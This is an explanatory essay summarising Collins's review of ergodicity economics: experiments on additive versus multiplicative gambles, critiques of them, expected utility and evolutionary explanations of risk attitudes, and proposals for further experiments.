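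In *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics*, Collins (2024) compares multiplicative and additive gambles by simulating 10,000 people who each start with $100 and toss a coin 100 times. When heads adds 50 per cent to their wealth and tails removes 40 per cent, the average person ends with $22,303 but the median person with 52 cents. When heads instead adds $50 and tails removes $40, the average and the median are both about $600. More than half of the people taking this additive gamble fall below zero at some point, so it is safe only for someone who can go into debt.

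In an experiment in Copenhagen, David Meder and colleagues tested whether people change their attitude to risk when the rule for their winnings changes. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (working paper 2019, published 2021), they concluded that people's choices came close to maximising growth over time. Their method drew many criticisms, including Collins's objection that they represented payoffs with abstract images instead of numbers.

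Benjamin Skjold and colleagues designed a new experiment in response and released their results in 2024. Collins describes the procedure:

1. The researchers assigned participants at random to start with either the additive or the multiplicative rule. Everyone later switched to the other.
2. Before each session, participants learned what a set of fractal images did to their wealth. One image might add a certain sum, for example, or multiply wealth by a certain fraction.
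3. The researchers tested whether participants had learned the order of the images and left those who had learned poorly out of the analysis.
4. Participants then made 160 choices between gambles, each represented by two images. After each choice, they saw the outcome and its effect on their wealth.

The team estimated each participant's relative risk aversion, which is 0 for risk neutrality and 1 for log utility. The overall estimate was 0.1 with the additive rule and about 1 with the multiplicative rule, although participants varied more in the multiplicative sessions. Collins has reservations about the design but calls this a strong result. The approach had predicted particular values, whereas expected utility theory allows many attitudes to risk.

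One of his reservations is that people might avoid a gamble because they aren't sure what its images mean. Another is that pay depended on a participant's points as a proportion of those held by a changing group of ten. If pay were simply a participant's share of all the points, maximising expected pay would require a relative risk aversion of 0.2 from someone holding a tenth of the points and 1 from someone holding half. Since fortunes spread more widely under multiplication, this payment rule could have made lucky participants more cautious in the multiplicative sessions.

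The estimates also leave out what participants owned outside the experiment. Someone with log utility whose entire wealth was $100 would refuse an even chance of gaining $50 or losing $40, but would accept it if they had another $10,000 in the bank. If the estimates are right, participants treated their wealth in the experiment almost as if it were all they had. Collins points out that this requires a psychological explanation, because a person who wanted to maximise the growth of their *total* wealth would also consider what they could do with the money afterwards.

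### Whether expected utility theory already explains the switch

Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang objected in 2020 that expected utility theory already covers such behaviour. The distinction between final-outcome and per-period utility helps show how it could.

Suppose someone has log utility over their final total for the session. Under the multiplicative rule, later gambles multiply their current points, so the person treats every gamble as if they had log utility over their current points. Under the additive rule, later gambles add to their current points. If the person has 100 points now and is sure to gain another 900 later, a small gamble today changes a final total of about 1,000, so their relative risk aversion measured against their current 100 points is only 0.1.

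These numbers are chosen to match the experimental estimate, and real participants can't be sure of their later gains. But the example shows that a person's attitude to each gamble can change even if what they ultimately want stays the same. An experiment could distinguish this explanation from ergodicity economics by varying how much participants expect to win later while keeping the additive rule and the current gamble the same. A planner with log utility over the final total would take more risk as the expected winnings rose, but someone who maximised growth one gamble at a time would not.

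### Growth that multiplies with separate luck

The experiments on additive and multiplicative gambles don't test the evolutionary argument for log utility, because that argument depends on shared risk and the participants gambled separately. Reproduction is also multiplicative, but selection favours risk neutrality about offspring number when the members of a large lineage face independent risks.

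Collins confirms this with a simulation in which one type of creature always leaves one offspring and the other gambles, leaving an average of either 0.6 or 1.5. These are the same factors as in the multiplicative gamble on wealth. When each gambler's luck is independent, a population of 10,000 gamblers grows by nearly 5 per cent a generation. Even if only one creature starts with the tendency to gamble, the tendency spreads in about 30 per cent of runs.

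Peters argued that an average over possible outcomes has no meaning for an individual, who can't pool results with copies of themselves in parallel universes. Collins thinks this misdescribes expected utility theory, and his simulation shows why the argument doesn't carry over to evolution. A gene has copies in many individuals in the same universe, so the number of copies can follow the average even though each individual gets only one result.

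Maximising the growth of one's own money may still make sense for someone who reinvests it, but doing so isn't evidence that our ancestors' lineages faced shared risk.

### What present choices can show about past selection

The laser experiment does vary whether risk is shared, but its groups are tiny compared with a lineage. Robson and Robalino acknowledge that a correlation between one person's consumption and that of a few others makes almost no difference in a large population. They suggest that people might still apply a rule of thumb that selection favoured for larger groups.

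Thirty-one people is close to the typical size of a hunter-gatherer group, estimated at about 30. The experiment might therefore trigger any rule that makes people cautious when their whole group faces the same danger. But a lineage spread over a hundred groups whose fortunes varied independently would face little shared risk if its members moved between them, as with the regions that mix in Dai's gamble. Selection would have strongly favoured such a rule only if many groups had suffered together, as they might in a regional drought.

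People could also have learned to dislike shared losses during their lifetimes. Neighbours can help a household that loses its harvest, but not if they have lost theirs too. Someone who had experienced this, or grown up with advice based on it, might stay cautious about shared outcomes even in a laboratory where nobody can help anyone. An inherited tendency and a learned habit would then produce the same choices.

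Some apparent attitudes to risk may have little to do with risk. Oprea (2024) asked people to value sets of 100 boxes containing various amounts of money, and found that familiar anomalies in choices about lotteries also appeared when the payment was certain. This suggests people make mistakes when they combine many amounts into a single value. Such mistakes could help explain why people stack fewer than 25 boxes when alone. They explain the social versions less convincingly, since the hanging stack seems at least as complicated as the ordinary one but did not make people more cautious.

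Probability matching, the habit of dividing guesses between two outcomes in proportion to how often they occur, is similarly difficult to interpret. If one outcome occurs 75 per cent of the time, always guessing it is right 75 per cent of the time, while matching is right only 62.5 per cent. Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo proposed an evolutionary explanation in 2011. Collins illustrates it with imaginary animals that divide their breeding between two places, much as Cooper's rabbits divide between two coats.

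Probability matching in people could be a remnant of a strategy that protected lineages whose members made different choices. But one person who alternates guesses in a laboratory does not get that protection, and might be looking for a pattern.

Even a clear attitude to risks with money may reveal little about attitudes to risks with offspring, because diminishing returns alone could make people cautious about money. Heller and Nehama note that if our ancestors' reproductive success did not rise linearly with consumption, the best degree of caution about money could differ from their model's prediction.

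The risks people take also depend on the kind of reward. Rosati and Hare (2016) let people learn the odds of gambles by experience and gave them real rewards. People took more risks for food and prizes than for money. An estimate of γ from cash payments therefore doesn't measure a person's attitude to risk in general. Food is also closer than money to what selection acted on for most of our ancestry.

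Further experiments could test predictions that follow from the evolutionary account but are less likely to follow from learned habits. Robson and Robalino point out that models with individuals of different ages predict particular differences between age groups in attitudes to correlated risks. Experimenters could also vary how many people share an outcome, from two to several thousand. If people dislike shared risk because of its effect on whole lineages, the dislike should be stronger when more people share the outcome, although a crude rule of thumb might produce the same response to a group of any size. Asking people to choose only for themselves, without seeing anyone else's choice, would remove both a leader's responsibility and the opportunity to copy.
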